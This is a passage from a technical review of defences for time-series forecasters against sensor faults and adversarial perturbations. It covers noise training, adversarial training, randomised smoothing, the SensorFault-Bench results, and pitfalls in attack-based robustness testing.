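Training with too little noise is still better than no defence, but training with too much can be worse. If the noise in service has variance $s$ below 1, training noise makes the model worse than no defence once its variance exceeds $2s/(1-s)$. For $s=0.25$ this limit is 0.67, which leaves room for error. For a good sensor with $s=0.01$ it is 0.0202, so an engineer who overestimates the standard deviation of the noise by more than about 42% would do better to add none.

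Overestimating the budget in adversarial training does more harm. In the next table, the attacker can move the reading by 0.5 and only the training budget varies.

| Training budget | Weight | Clean MSE | Worst-case MSE at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Training with half the true budget achieves 70% of the possible reduction in worst-case error, with about a fifth of the increase in clean error. Training with twice the true budget produces a forecaster that barely uses its input and does worse than the undefended one even under attack. Someone unsure of the budget should therefore start low. Road-traffic tests by Liu and colleagues also support this, since disturbing 10% of the sensors in training worked better than disturbing 80%.

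The training records already contain the sensor's everyday noise, so the variance to add is only the noise variance expected in service minus the noise variance in the records. If two sensors measure the same quantity with independent noise, the noise variance in the records can be estimated as half the variance of the difference between their readings.

### How often the disturbance occurs

Adding noise of variance 0.25 to every training window reduces the average error only when more than 44% of histories are noisy, as calculated earlier. When noise is less frequent, adding it to only the share of windows expected to be noisy avoids the increase in error. The table gives the MSE averaged over clean and noisy histories.

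| Share of noisy histories | No defence | Noise in every training window | Noise in the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1920 | 0.2237 | 0.1920 |
| 10% | 0.2103 | 0.2354 | 0.2098 |
| 50% | 0.2913 | 0.2872 | 0.2800 |
| 100% | 0.3925 | 0.3520 | 0.3520 |

Using the expected share never does worse than using no defence, but when noise is rare, the gain shrinks with the square of the noise's frequency. When 10% of histories are noisy, using the expected share lowers the average error by 0.2%.

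The gain is small because a single weight has to serve both clean and noisy histories. If a detector could pick out the noisy ones, the engineer could use the hardened model only for those, and the gain at 10% would be eight times as large. Noise makes a history look rougher, so a network that reads 96 values can learn some of this switching by itself. The one-weight example therefore probably understates what a network can gain.

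Average error also weights mistakes during a fault the same as any others. If a large error does more harm while a sensor is down, the engineer can add noise to a larger share of training windows than the share of histories that are noisy in use. When 10% of histories are noisy, adding noise to every training window is worthwhile if a unit of squared error does more than 7.2 times as much harm during a fault as at other times.

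Milder faults reduce the gain from a fixed defence in the same way. In the one-weight example, halving the variance of the noise in service cuts the hardened forecaster's advantage under noise from 0.041 to 0.004. Windmann and colleagues found a similar effect when they rescored their models with more weight on mild faults, which halved the mean squared severity. The reduction in worst fault-time MSE from adversarial training fell from 0.038 to 0.013 on Beijing air-quality data and from 0.026 to 0.012 on wind-turbine data. Training on simulated faults had lowered the air-quality error by 0.007, but under the new weighting it raised the error by 0.001.

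### Slower response to real change

A hardened forecaster also underreacts to correct readings. After a true jump to 3, the forecaster trained at variance 0.25 predicts 2.16, 0.54 too low on average. Its MSE after such readings is 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the undefended forecaster. The clean MSE averaged over all readings rises by only 0.03, because readings this large are rare. Readings more than two standard deviations from the mean make up under 5% of the data but account for 26% of the added error.

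In a network, the loss of accuracy can fall almost entirely on the unusual readings. Suppose that 5% of readings contain a spike of random size with standard deviation 3 and the rest are exact. The best possible forecast from one reading is then no longer a straight line. After a reading of 1, which is almost certainly genuine, the forecast is 0.88 instead of 0.90. After a reading of 3, which is a spike about half the time, it is 1.51 instead of 2.70. The clean MSE rises only modestly, from 0.19 to about 0.21, but readings beyond two standard deviations account for about 94% of the increase, and the forecaster now misses nearly half of every large real jump.

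There is little direct evidence on how hardened forecasters handle peaks and incidents. The clearest comes from Bai and colleagues' traffic-accident forecasts, in which standard adversarial training lowered recall on clean data in both New York and Chicago. Most other studies average the error over all test windows. Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that their averages do not show how errors are distributed over time, and recommend setting deployment limits that account for rare, serious errors. A simple check is to compute the error on clean data separately for the windows that follow the largest real changes, before and after hardening.

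Some methods apply a different strength to each training window. Zhong and colleagues object to discarding suspicious windows because this can remove valid rare events that resemble noise. Their method, DropoutTS, keeps every window and sets its dropout rate from a noise score, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within each batch. The window with the highest score therefore gets the most dropout even if the whole batch is clean, unless training flattens the curve that turns scores into dropout rates. If that window contains a real jump, the network learns less from it.

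### What a smoothing guarantee costs

Randomised smoothing has a strength as well, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise added at prediction time. Yoon and colleagues prove a limit on how far a small change to the history can move the smoothed forecast distribution. When that distribution is normal with standard deviation $s_f$, their limit works out to $s_f/\sigma$ per unit of change, measured as the average gap between matching quantiles. For the undefended one-weight forecaster, $s_f^2=0.19+0.81\sigma^2$, which gives:

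| Smoothing $\sigma$ | Forecast variance | Guaranteed limit on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 4.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The forecast actually moves by 0.9 per unit of change at every $\sigma$. With little smoothing, the guarantee allows nearly five times that much movement. With $\sigma=1$, the guarantee is close to the actual movement, but the forecast range is as wide as that of a forecaster that ignores the history.

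### Why a defence can improve clean accuracy

Hardening has often lowered the error on clean data, for example in noise training on DeepAR and in forecasts of Tokyo trading volume, probably by reducing overfitting. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) analyses adversarial training with both limited and unlimited data. It uses a linear regression with $p$ independent normal inputs and $n$ training examples, where the attacker may move the input vector by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

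With unlimited data, every best compromise between clean and worst-case error has the weights

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_0}{1+\gamma},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true weight vector and $\gamma\ge 0$ grows with the attacker's budget and shrinks as clean error counts for more. The relative sizes of the weights stay the same. The weights of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.66, from training on clean, half-attacked and fully attacked windows, lie on this curve for the running example. No training method can do better than the curve. Adversarial training reaches it as $n/p$ grows, provided that someone picks a suitable training budget, which may differ from the attacker's.

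Javanmard and colleagues find that small and moderate perturbation budgets lower the clean error when there are fewer examples than weights. The benefit fades as data become plentiful. At ten examples per weight, the clean error barely changes at very small budgets, then rises quickly as the budget grows.

Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, gives a rule for how much noise a given amount of data justifies. Noise training of a linear model is ridge regression, and for independent standardised inputs the noise variance with the lowest clean error is approximately

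$$v^*=\frac{p}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of the target. With the running example's values of 0.19 and 0.81, this is about 0.02 at ten examples per weight and 0.23 at one. Noise of variance 0.25 raises the clean error by 17% when data are unlimited, but it is close to ideal for clean accuracy when there are only as many examples as weights.

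Forecasting datasets contain far fewer independent examples than training windows, because the windows overlap. A linear forecaster that takes 96 readings as input has 96 weights for each forecast step. The hourly transformer data supply 8,545 training windows, or 89 per weight, but only about 45 of them can be chosen without overlap. Overlapping windows add some information, so the effective number per weight is between 0.5 and 89. This shortage of data may be one reason hardening so often improves clean forecasts.

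The size of the trade-off also depends on the system. The Kalman filter estimates a hidden state, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements, and under standard assumptions it is the most accurate linear method. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) designs a version that resists attack and links its robustness to how clearly the measurements reveal the state. If a sensor registers only a tenth of each real change, the filter has to multiply its readings by ten, which also multiplies any false change by ten. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on how much accuracy a robust filter loses on undisturbed data.

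Some reported gains may not come from the defence. Anand and Pappas fine-tuned one electricity forecaster in three ways, with attacks whose average size ranged from 236 to 634. The clean MAE fell from 48.2 to between 46.2 and 46.4 in every case. The improvement hardly varied with the strength of the attacks, which suggests that the extra training caused it. They also scored the models on only 50 test windows, so the 4% difference could be due to chance.

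### Choosing the strength on validation data

In the running example, validation error on clean data is always lowest with no training noise. With real data, it can be lowest with some noise, but only as much as helps against overfitting.

Windmann and colleagues normally select models by their error on clean validation data. In a separate check, they selected by the worst error on validation data with simulated faults, which changed the chosen variant in 18 of 28 searches. The table gives the average change in degradation from each defence, so lower is better.

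| Defence and data | Selected on clean data | Selected on faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Fault augmentation, air quality | −0.039 | −0.090 |
| Fault augmentation, wind turbine | −0.019 | −0.044 |
| Fault augmentation, freeway traffic | −0.025 | −0.065 |
| Noise training, wind turbine | −0.036 | −0.081 |

Selection on faulty data more than doubled the benefit in all four cases, but it sometimes reduced clean accuracy. Noise training had already raised the clean MSE on air quality by 0.026, about 8%, and the new selection raised it by 0.036. On freeway traffic, fault augmentation no longer reduced clean MSE, which it had previously lowered by 0.013.

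These are favourable conditions, because the validation faults appear to have been of the same eight kinds as the test faults. An engineer who doesn't know which faults will occur can train on one set of faults, choose the strength on a second and keep a third, ideally recorded from the real system, for the final test. The validation score should weight clean and faulty histories by how often each occurs in service. A score based on faulty histories alone would again select the forecaster that does better only when noise is frequent.

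Clean validation error can also be misleading when choosing a network. *TS-Fault* (2026) ranked 21 forecasters by clean accuracy and by robustness to simulated faults, and found a rank correlation of −0.54 between the two. iTransformer ranked third on clean data and last in robustness. The three most robust models were older networks that ranked 12th, 14th and 16th on clean data. Part of this pattern probably comes from ranking robustness by relative degradation, which favours inaccurate models. When the ranking used average error under faults instead, the large pre-trained models came last, because a few extreme failures dominated their averages.

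Random variation between training runs can also make one strength look best when it isn't. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* trained each of 186 configurations 100 times with different random seeds. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. Even without such outliers, if five strengths are equally good and someone trains one model at each, the best result will typically beat the average by about 1.2 standard deviations through luck alone. Averaging five runs per strength cuts this to about 0.5. Comparing medians instead of means keeps one failed run from ruling out a good setting.

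### What the training costs

The table lists the number of passes per weight update. One pass is a forward and a backward run through the network on one batch, and $K$ is the number of attack steps.

| Training | Passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, noise or simulated faults | 1 |
| Consistency penalty with random disturbance | 2 |
| Adversarial, one step | 2 |
| Adversarial, $K$ steps | $K+1$ |
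| TRADES, $K$ steps | $K+2$ |

The 100-step search that Heinrich and colleagues used for wind power therefore takes about 101 times the computation of ordinary training.

If ordinary training takes 20 epochs, running ten attack steps throughout would take as much computation as 220 ordinary epochs. Training normally for 20 epochs and then fine-tuning for one epoch with attacks would take as much as 31. Anand and Pappas attack even fewer windows, drawing 1,000 at a time for the electricity forecaster, about 3% of its training data. With ten attack steps, each such round would take about a third as much computation as an ordinary epoch.

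Tuning the strength of a defence multiplies the compute needed for training. Windmann and colleagues tried up to 40 settings for each combination of dataset, network and defence. Trying 40 settings of adversarial training with ten attack steps takes as much compute as 440 ordinary training runs, while 40 settings of noise training take as much as 40. Windmann and colleagues' main experiment needed 2,236 training runs and about 624 hours on partitions of Nvidia H100 processors, an average of 17 minutes per run. The freeway data, with 862 series, took 82% of that time. They do not break the hours down by defence, so the time spent on adversarial training is unknown.

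## Results under simulated sensor faults

Those 2,236 training runs come from SensorFault-Bench, which Windmann and colleagues built around their eight simulated faults. It compares each of seven ways of making a forecaster more robust with the same network trained without it. In their survey of earlier work, Windmann and colleagues found no other benchmark that combines a range of sensor faults with such a comparison.

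### Eight faults and four forecasting tasks

Two of the tasks forecast a single target six hours ahead. One forecasts the concentration of fine dust (PM2.5) at a Beijing monitoring station from 12 pollution and weather channels, and the other forecasts the power of one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm from 65 channels. The remaining two tasks forecast every channel 96 hours ahead, one for the seven channels of the h1 transformer data and the other for the 862 freeway sensors. All four tasks use a 96-hour history.

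The table gives the strongest version of each fault, with sizes in standard deviations of the training data.

| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | Adds 0.75 to the whole history |
| Attenuation | Shrinks every reading's distance from the mean to a quarter |
| Noise | Adds random noise with standard deviation 1 |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 to one reading |
| Stretched time | Replays a 48-hour stretch at a fifth of its speed |
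| Compressed time | Replays a 48-hour stretch at ten times its speed, repeating the last value if the data run out |
| Frozen sensor | Repeats the first reading for the other 95 hours |
| Missing data | Repeats the last valid reading for 48 hours, on all channels at once |

For each of 10,000 test windows, the procedure draws a severity between 0 and 1 and scales the fault to match. At 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the frozen sensor repeats one reading for half the history. All faults except missing data affect only some channels, from one at the lowest severities to half at the highest. Windmann and colleagues average the error over severities and report each model's degradation under its worst fault.

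This averaging makes the scores look mild. On the Beijing data, a fault disturbs an average of three of the 11 eligible channels, so it reaches the PM2.5 readings in only about 27% of tests. If the other channels mattered little, an average degradation of 1.4 would mean a degradation of about 2.5 when the PM2.5 sensor failed.

Windmann and colleagues applied the defences to five networks: DLinear, PatchTST, GRU (recurrent), ModernTCN (convolutional) and TSMixer (fully connected layers). They tuned every combination within the same budget and chose the settings by validation error on clean data. They then repeated the search and training with two more random seeds. Figures below come from the first seed unless otherwise stated.

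### Forecasters without a defence

Each cell gives the MSE on clean data, then the MSE under the fault that harmed that model most. The naive forecaster repeats the last reading on the first two datasets and the last 24 hours on the others.

| Forecaster | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer h1 | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.353 / 0.477 | 0.389 / 0.514 | 0.634 / 0.817 | 1.270 / 1.537 |
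| DLinear | 0.329 / 0.536 | 0.340 / 0.428 | 0.438 / 0.548 | 0.684 / 0.806 |
| GRU | 0.281 / 0.352 | 0.346 / 0.368 | 0.664 / 0.707 | 0.726 / 0.932 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 / 0.452 | 0.336 / 0.397 | 0.462 / 0.562 | 0.575 / 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.359 / 0.414 | 0.353 / 0.443 | 0.475 / 0.555 | 0.631 / 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.338 / 0.465 | 0.354 / 0.426 | 0.431 / 0.566 | 0.453 / 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 / 0.429 | 0.401 / 0.466 | 0.496 / 0.718 | 0.602 / 1.150 |

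The Beijing data was the only dataset where the network with the lowest clean error was also the best under its worst fault. On the wind data, GRU ranked third among the trained networks on clean histories and first under faults.

Chronos-2, Amazon's pre-trained model, was not trained on any of the four datasets. On clean data, it was barely more accurate than repeating the last reading for Beijing and slightly less accurate for wind. Its clean error on the freeway data was respectable, but frozen sensors nearly doubled it (a degradation of 1.91). Chronos-2's degradation was at most 1.12 under value faults and 1.32 under timing faults. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the model has only the history to distinguish a fault from a calm period when the readings are flat, while a network trained on the task has learned how the series normally behaves. They did not test this explanation.

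On the two single-target datasets, value faults, mostly noise, did the most harm to every forecaster except Chronos-2 on the Beijing data. On the other two datasets, the worst fault was always missing data or a frozen sensor. Timing faults were not the worst in any of the 28 combinations of forecaster and dataset.

The forecast target largely determines which kind of fault does the most damage. When Windmann and colleagues retrained on the transformer data to forecast only the oil temperature, with the same seven input channels, the worst fault at the 96-hour horizon changed from a gap or frozen sensor to a value fault for all seven forecasters. Shortening the horizon to six hours had much less effect. This is probably because oil temperature changes slowly, so an old reading stays nearly right for a long time, whereas electrical load swings every day. Choosing a defence therefore requires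 knowing the forecast target as well as the sensors.

### Where value faults do the most harm

The next table shows the average change from each defence across the five networks. Negative numbers are improvements. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained networks. The adaptive loss replaces squared error with a function that learns how much to discount large errors. The average for instance normalisation covers only four networks because PatchTST already includes it.

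| Defence | Beijing: degradation | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE | Wind: degradation | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −0.136 | +0.004 | −0.038 | −0.059 | −0.005 | −0.026 |
| Noise training | −0.146 | +0.026 | −0.018 | −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.016 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | +0.005 | −0.007 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.008 |
| Randomised smoothing | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.003 | −0.002 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
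| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.023 | −0.007 | −0.016 |
| Adaptive loss | −0.024 | +0.001 | −0.005 | +0.144 | +0.040 | +0.102 |
| Instance normalisation | +0.053 | +0.005 | +0.025 | +0.110 | −0.001 | +0.037 |

Adversarial training and noise training reduced degradation most on both datasets, and both reduced it with the other two seeds as well. With the second seed on the Beijing data, however, the ensemble reduced it more than either. Windmann and colleagues give 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the five networks. For adversarial training, the interval is −0.246 to −0.033 on the Beijing data and −0.104 to −0.018 on the wind data. These intervals measure how much a result depends on the choice of networks, but not how much it varies between training runs.

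On the Beijing data, adversarial training reduced degradation more for the more fragile networks. DLinear, the most fragile, started at a degradation of 1.628 and improved by 0.335, while TSMixer, the least fragile, started at 1.153 and improved by only 0.005. The other three networks fell between these two, and the more fragile ones again improved more.

Of the two leading defences, adversarial training lowers average error on the Beijing data when the worst fault is present more than about 10% of the time, while noise training does so only above about 59%. Most of the error that noise training adds on clean data comes from TSMixer, whose clean MSE rose from 0.359 to 0.464. Without TSMixer, the threshold for noise training falls to about 11%.

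On the Beijing data, GRU without any defence had a lower MSE during faults than any of the other four networks with any of the seven defences, in all three seeds. Switching to GRU would therefore have reduced the error more than adding a defence to another network.

The gains are also smaller when averaged over all eight faults instead of measured on the worst one. On the Beijing data, adversarial training lowers average degradation by 0.034 and noise training by 0.042. Both defences mostly removed the network's greatest weakness, its sensitivity to noise, and did not make it much less sensitive to faults in general.

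Fault augmentation had less than a third of their effect on the Beijing data. We would expect this from the earlier two-reading example, because none of the seven faults used in training resembles independent noise. The adaptive loss did badly on the wind data. There is no strong reason to expect it to help, because discounting large errors protects training against false targets, and the faults here are in the input history.

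### How much depends on one lucky or unlucky model

Fault augmentation lowered average degradation on the Beijing data by 0.039 with the first seed and 0.218 with the second, but raised it by 0.009 with the third. On the wind data, it lowered average degradation by 0.019 with the first seed and 0.052 with the third, but raised it by 0.043 with the second.

On the Beijing data, the variation comes from PatchTST. Without a defence, its degradation was 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347 with the three seeds, although its clean MSE stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. In the second run, the search had picked a version that was very sensitive to a single spike. Fault augmentation reduced its degradation by 1.015, accounting for nearly all of the average gain. Without PatchTST, the average changes were −0.033, −0.018 and −0.029, a small but consistent improvement.

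Windmann and colleagues then looked at the 14 PatchTST settings whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best in that second run. The four that combined a wide network with a high learning rate had an average degradation of 2.39, and all were most vulnerable to spikes. The other ten averaged 1.33 and were most vulnerable to noise. The two groups had almost the same average clean test error (0.340 and 0.336), so an engineer following the usual validation procedure would have had no reason to avoid the fragile group. Testing the 14 settings once on simulated spikes would have separated the groups and taken very little computation compared with training a defence.

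On the wind data, fault augmentation had very little effect except on one network per seed. Most of the gain with the first and third seeds came from TSMixer, and most of the loss with the second came from PatchTST.

### Where readings freeze or go missing

| Defence | Transformer: degradation | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE | Freeway: degradation | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
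| PGD adversarial training | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.005 | +0.023 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Noise training | −0.004 | +0.009 | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.002 | −0.025 | −0.013 | −0.026 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.021 | +0.011 | +0.008 |
| Ensemble | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.007 | −0.019 | −0.017 | −0.037 |
| Adaptive loss | +0.001 | +0.033 | +0.037 | −0.007 | +0.075 | +0.100 |
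| Instance normalisation | +0.124 | −0.045 | +0.010 | +0.267 | −0.063 | +0.071 |

On the transformer data, only instance normalisation changed degradation by more than 0.005, and it made it worse.

On the freeway data, adversarial training lowered the error both with and without faults, but it raised degradation, the ratio of fault-time to clean error. The clearest case is TSMixer, whose clean MSE fell from 0.631 to 0.570 and whose fault-time MSE fell from 0.814 to 0.783. Its ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.37 because the clean error fell proportionally more. The drop in fault-time error is less certain for the five networks together, because with the second seed adversarial training raised that error by 0.012 on average.

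Fault augmentation had the largest average reduction in degradation on the freeway data, and average degradation fell with all three seeds. Windmann and colleagues consider this the method's only dependable success. The interval still includes zero (−0.102 to 0.028) because the benefit comes almost entirely from PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174, 0.087 and 0.244 with the three seeds. The average degradation of the other four networks rose by about 0.01 with each seed.

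With the first and third seeds, fault augmentation reduced PatchTST's MSE during faults to about 0.68, the lowest of any combination in the freeway test, without changing its error on clean data.

Smoothing also appears to reduce degradation on the freeway data, again because of PatchTST. The model's clean MSE rose by 0.059, which lowered its ratio of fault-time to clean error even though its fault-time error also rose.

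### Why resistance to small changes need not cover a gap

Noise and PGD training both use small changes to each reading, whereas a gap replaces readings outright. Suppose a series repeats exactly every day, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the sensor freezes at a random hour, the root-mean-square difference between the repeated value and the true one is about 1.4 standard deviations, and the error lasts as long as the gap.

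Three forecasters predict the value at a given hour tomorrow from the readings at the same hour on the last two days. The first copies the more recent day, the second averages the two days, and the third also averages them but drops a day if its readings form a flat line. All three make no errors on clean data. The table gives their MSE under noise with standard deviation 0.5, under an attacker who can move each reading by 0.5, and under a gap that hides one of the two days, chosen at random.

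| Forecaster | Noise | Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the more recent day | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| Averages both days | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Averages, but drops a flat day | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 |

The three forecasters do equally well under the attack, so adversarial training gives no reason to prefer any of them. Noise training favours averaging, which happens to halve the error during a gap, but it can't distinguish the second forecaster from the third. The difference between those two shows only when the training histories contain flat stretches, such as those that packet loss leaves in fault augmentation.

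The last forecaster also has to treat some histories differently from others, but a linear model applies the same weights to all of them. This fits DLinear's result on the freeway data, where fault augmentation changed its degradation by only 0.001. It does not explain why GRU and TSMixer, which could in principle learn to distinguish between histories, gained nothing either.

Missing data also limits any defence because it affects every channel at once, so a network that combines series can't compensate by using a neighbouring sensor.

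### Ensembles and instance normalisation

Ensembles reduced error most consistently. They lowered the average clean MSE on all four datasets with all three seeds, and the fault-time MSE in 11 of those 12 cases. The exception was the Beijing data with the third seed, where the ensemble of PatchTST models was far more fragile than the single model it replaced.

Averaging cancels errors that differ between the networks but not errors they share, and all members of an ensemble receive the same faulty history. This is probably why ensembles reduced error much more reliably than they reduced degradation. An ensemble also has to run every member for each forecast.

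Reversible instance normalisation raised both average degradation and average fault-time error for every dataset and seed. The harm was greatest on the freeway data, where degradation rose by between 0.267 and 0.291. A persistent fault changes the mean and standard deviation used for rescaling, so it affects the whole rescaled history and then the level of the forecast.

It would still be a mistake to remove normalisation from a freeway forecaster on this evidence. On the freeway data it lowered the clean MSE by 0.063 and raised the MSE under the worst fault by 0.071, so it reduces the average error as long as that fault is present less than about 47% of the time. On the transformer data the limit is about 82%. Averaged over all eight faults, normalisation lowered the fault-time error on these two datasets by 0.011 and 0.026 respectively. On the Beijing data it raised the average error with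 and without faults, so there is little reason to use it there.

### Changing the model instead of the training data

*Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting under Realistic Corruptions* (2026) tries to make the network itself less sensitive by changing the attention layer, the part of a Transformer that decides how much weight each past moment gets. A standard layer compares all moments in the same way, while the new one learns a separate measure of distance for each comparison, adapted to the local shape of the data. The paper also introduces TSRBench, a benchmark that tests forecasters on spikes and level shifts of adjustable severity. On it, the new layer reduced degradation and outperformed both Transformer and linear forecasters. The benchmark covers only these value faults, not gaps, which did the most harm on the freeway data.

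DropoutTS, from Zhong and colleagues, keeps the network's architecture and adjusts how much dropout each training history receives. They tested it on seven real datasets and a synthetic benchmark that pairs four kinds of clean signal with Gaussian noise, extreme outliers or missing values. DropoutTS is meant to stop a network from memorising noise already in its training records. Its average improvement of 9.8% is therefore for a different problem from the one in SensorFault-Bench, where the training records are mostly sound and the fault arrives later.

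Its noise score would also miss several of the faults above. The score first removes a straight line from the history, which also removes any constant offset. A history that is frozen throughout is itself a straight line, so it scores zero and the method would treat it as clean. Dropout also normally acts only during training, so it does not change how the finished network handles a suspicious history.

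SensorFault-Bench does not include the new attention layer or DropoutTS, so nobody can yet rank their gains against those of noise training or adversarial training. Neither method changes the histories or targets, so an engineer could combine either one with fault augmentation.

### What the simulation leaves out

In SensorFault-Bench, a gap starts at a random point in the history, and by the sampling rule it reaches the latest reading in only about 1.5% of the missing-data tests. In a live system that forecasts hourly, a 20-hour sensor outage overlaps the history of 115 forecasts, and the sensor is still down for 20 of them (17%). The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about forecasts made during an outage, which are often the ones an operator cares about most.

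*Taming the Recent-Data Bias* (2026) finds that existing forecasters rely too heavily on the newest readings, so disturbances in those readings do particular damage. If this holds for the five networks tested here, their errors during an outage would be higher than the fault-time errors in the tables. The paper proposes a method, TameR, that makes more use of the rest of the history.

A forecaster can also look robust or fragile depending on which faults are tested. In *TS-Fault*, the benchmark that ranked 21 forecasters by clean accuracy and robustness, a forecaster that repeats the last reading had exactly the same error with and without faults for two of the four fault types. For another type, its error rose by about 27,400%.

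SensorFault-Bench also applies one fault at a time, but real faults often occur together. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery corrupted every temperature sensor at once. Their value faults never affect more than half of the channels. When they set the share of affected channels to half at every severity, average degradation rose on all four datasets, by 0.148 on the Beijing data. The most harmful type of fault stayed the same for every forecaster. Reversing the sign of the offsets and spikes barely changed the results.

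Faults of equal severity can differ in physical size from one sensor to another. An offset of 0.75 standard deviations may be an ordinary calibration error for one sensor and impossible for another. Windmann and colleagues took some ranges from published fault studies but set the final limits to make datasets comparable, and they did not estimate how often each fault occurs. They recommend validating a forecaster on recorded faults from the system where it will run.

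The limit of 40 trials per combination may have affected the ranking of the defences. Adversarial training has more settings to tune than noise training, including the perturbation budget, the number of steps and the step size, so 40 trials cover its options less thoroughly. Its results might have been better with more tuning.

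## Testing a hardened forecaster against an attacker

An attack test can prove that a forecaster is weak, but not that it is robust. If the attack multiplies the error by five, the weakness is real. If the error barely changes, either the forecaster is robust or the attack was poor, and the result alone doesn't show which. Simulated sensor faults don't have this problem because they don't require a search.

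### Searches that stop short

A gradient search that takes three steps of 0.05 can move a reading by at most 0.15, even if the budget is larger. In the earlier one-weight attack with a budget of 0.5, the full search raised the squared error from 0.04 to 0.42. Three steps of 0.05 raise it only to 0.11, so a tester who stopped there would report about a quarter of the true worst-case error.

Anand and Pappas attacked their state-space forecaster in two ways before any hardening. The first attack was PGD, and the second used only data, with no access to the model. Their forecaster is close to linear, so scaling the whole history scales the forecast by about the same factor. The attacker rescales the history as much as possible without triggering an alarm on forecast errors. The table gives the MAE.

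| Data | No attack | PGD | Data-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

On the births data, this PGD search alone would have made the forecaster look immune, but the cruder attack multiplied its error by 2.4. On river flow, PGD made the forecasts more accurate than they were on the unaltered inputs, so the search had clearly failed.

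On the traffic data, PGD also fell well short of the largest error possible without triggering the alarm. The alarm allows errors with a Euclidean length of up to 1 over the 12 forecast steps, which caps the MAE at $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289. The data-only attack reached 90% of that cap and PGD reached 24%.

The data-only attack is less practical than its name suggests. It needs the true future and the alarm threshold, so a real attacker would have to use a forecast in place of the true future and guess the threshold. Anand and Pappas tested it on 50 windows and only on the undefended model. Their hardened traffic model had a 5% lower error than the original under PGD, but its error under the stronger attack is unknown.

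### Budgets beyond the one used in training

A defence can work at one attack budget and fail at a larger one, so a test at a single budget can miss the failure. Liu and colleagues attacked forecasts of ten related series, with a budget that included a limit on how many series the attacker could alter. Under their generator attack on the Traffic data, noise training lowered the loss from 0.24 to 0.18 when the attacker could alter one series, but raised it from 0.22 to 0.26 when the attacker could alter three.

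Testing several budgets also checks the attack itself. An attacker with a larger budget can always use less of it, so the true worst-case error never falls as the budget grows. Some of the errors Liu and colleagues report do fall. Under the same attack on the Electricity data, the mini-max model's loss was 0.81 when the attacker could alter three series and 0.53 when it could alter five. The true worst-case loss with five series is at least 0.81, so the attack underestimated it.

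The correction replaces each loss with the highest loss measured at that attack budget or any smaller one. With nine series altered, the published losses are 0.65 for the mini-max model, 0.81 for noise training and 1.03 for no defence. After the correction they are 0.81, 0.84 and 1.03. The mini-max model's lead over noise training falls from 0.16 to 0.03, which is far smaller than the error bars of about 0.28.

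### Pretrained forecasters and blocked gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient, which some models don't have. Suppose the one-weight forecaster first rounds its reading to the nearest half. A tiny change in the reading then doesn't change the forecast, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. But lowering the reading from 1 to 0.5 still shifts the forecast by 0.45, as it would without the rounding.

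Zhang and colleagues encountered this when they attacked six pretrained forecasters that had received no further training. They used histories of 128 readings from eight datasets. One attack was PGD with 300 steps, and the other was a query attack, which uses only the model's forecasts. It tries small changes to the history and keeps those that make the forecasts worse. The table shows their results, converted to degradation and averaged over the datasets.

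| Model | PGD | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| TimeMoE | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| UniTS | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| Moirai | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| Chronos | not reported | 1.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | not reported | 2.35 |

The query attack did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. An attacker who knows the weights, as PGD assumes, can do everything a query attacker can, so PGD underestimates how vulnerable TimeMoE is, and TimeMoE looks like the most robust model under PGD alone. TimeMoE has a gate that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete values, which also obstructs gradients. Judged by the more damaging attack on each model, UniTS is more robust than TimeMoE and Moirai.

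All six lost accuracy, but the averages reflect fairly heavy tampering. The attacker could alter between a quarter of the history and all of it. For a history with variance 1, the budget for each altered reading ranged from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one.

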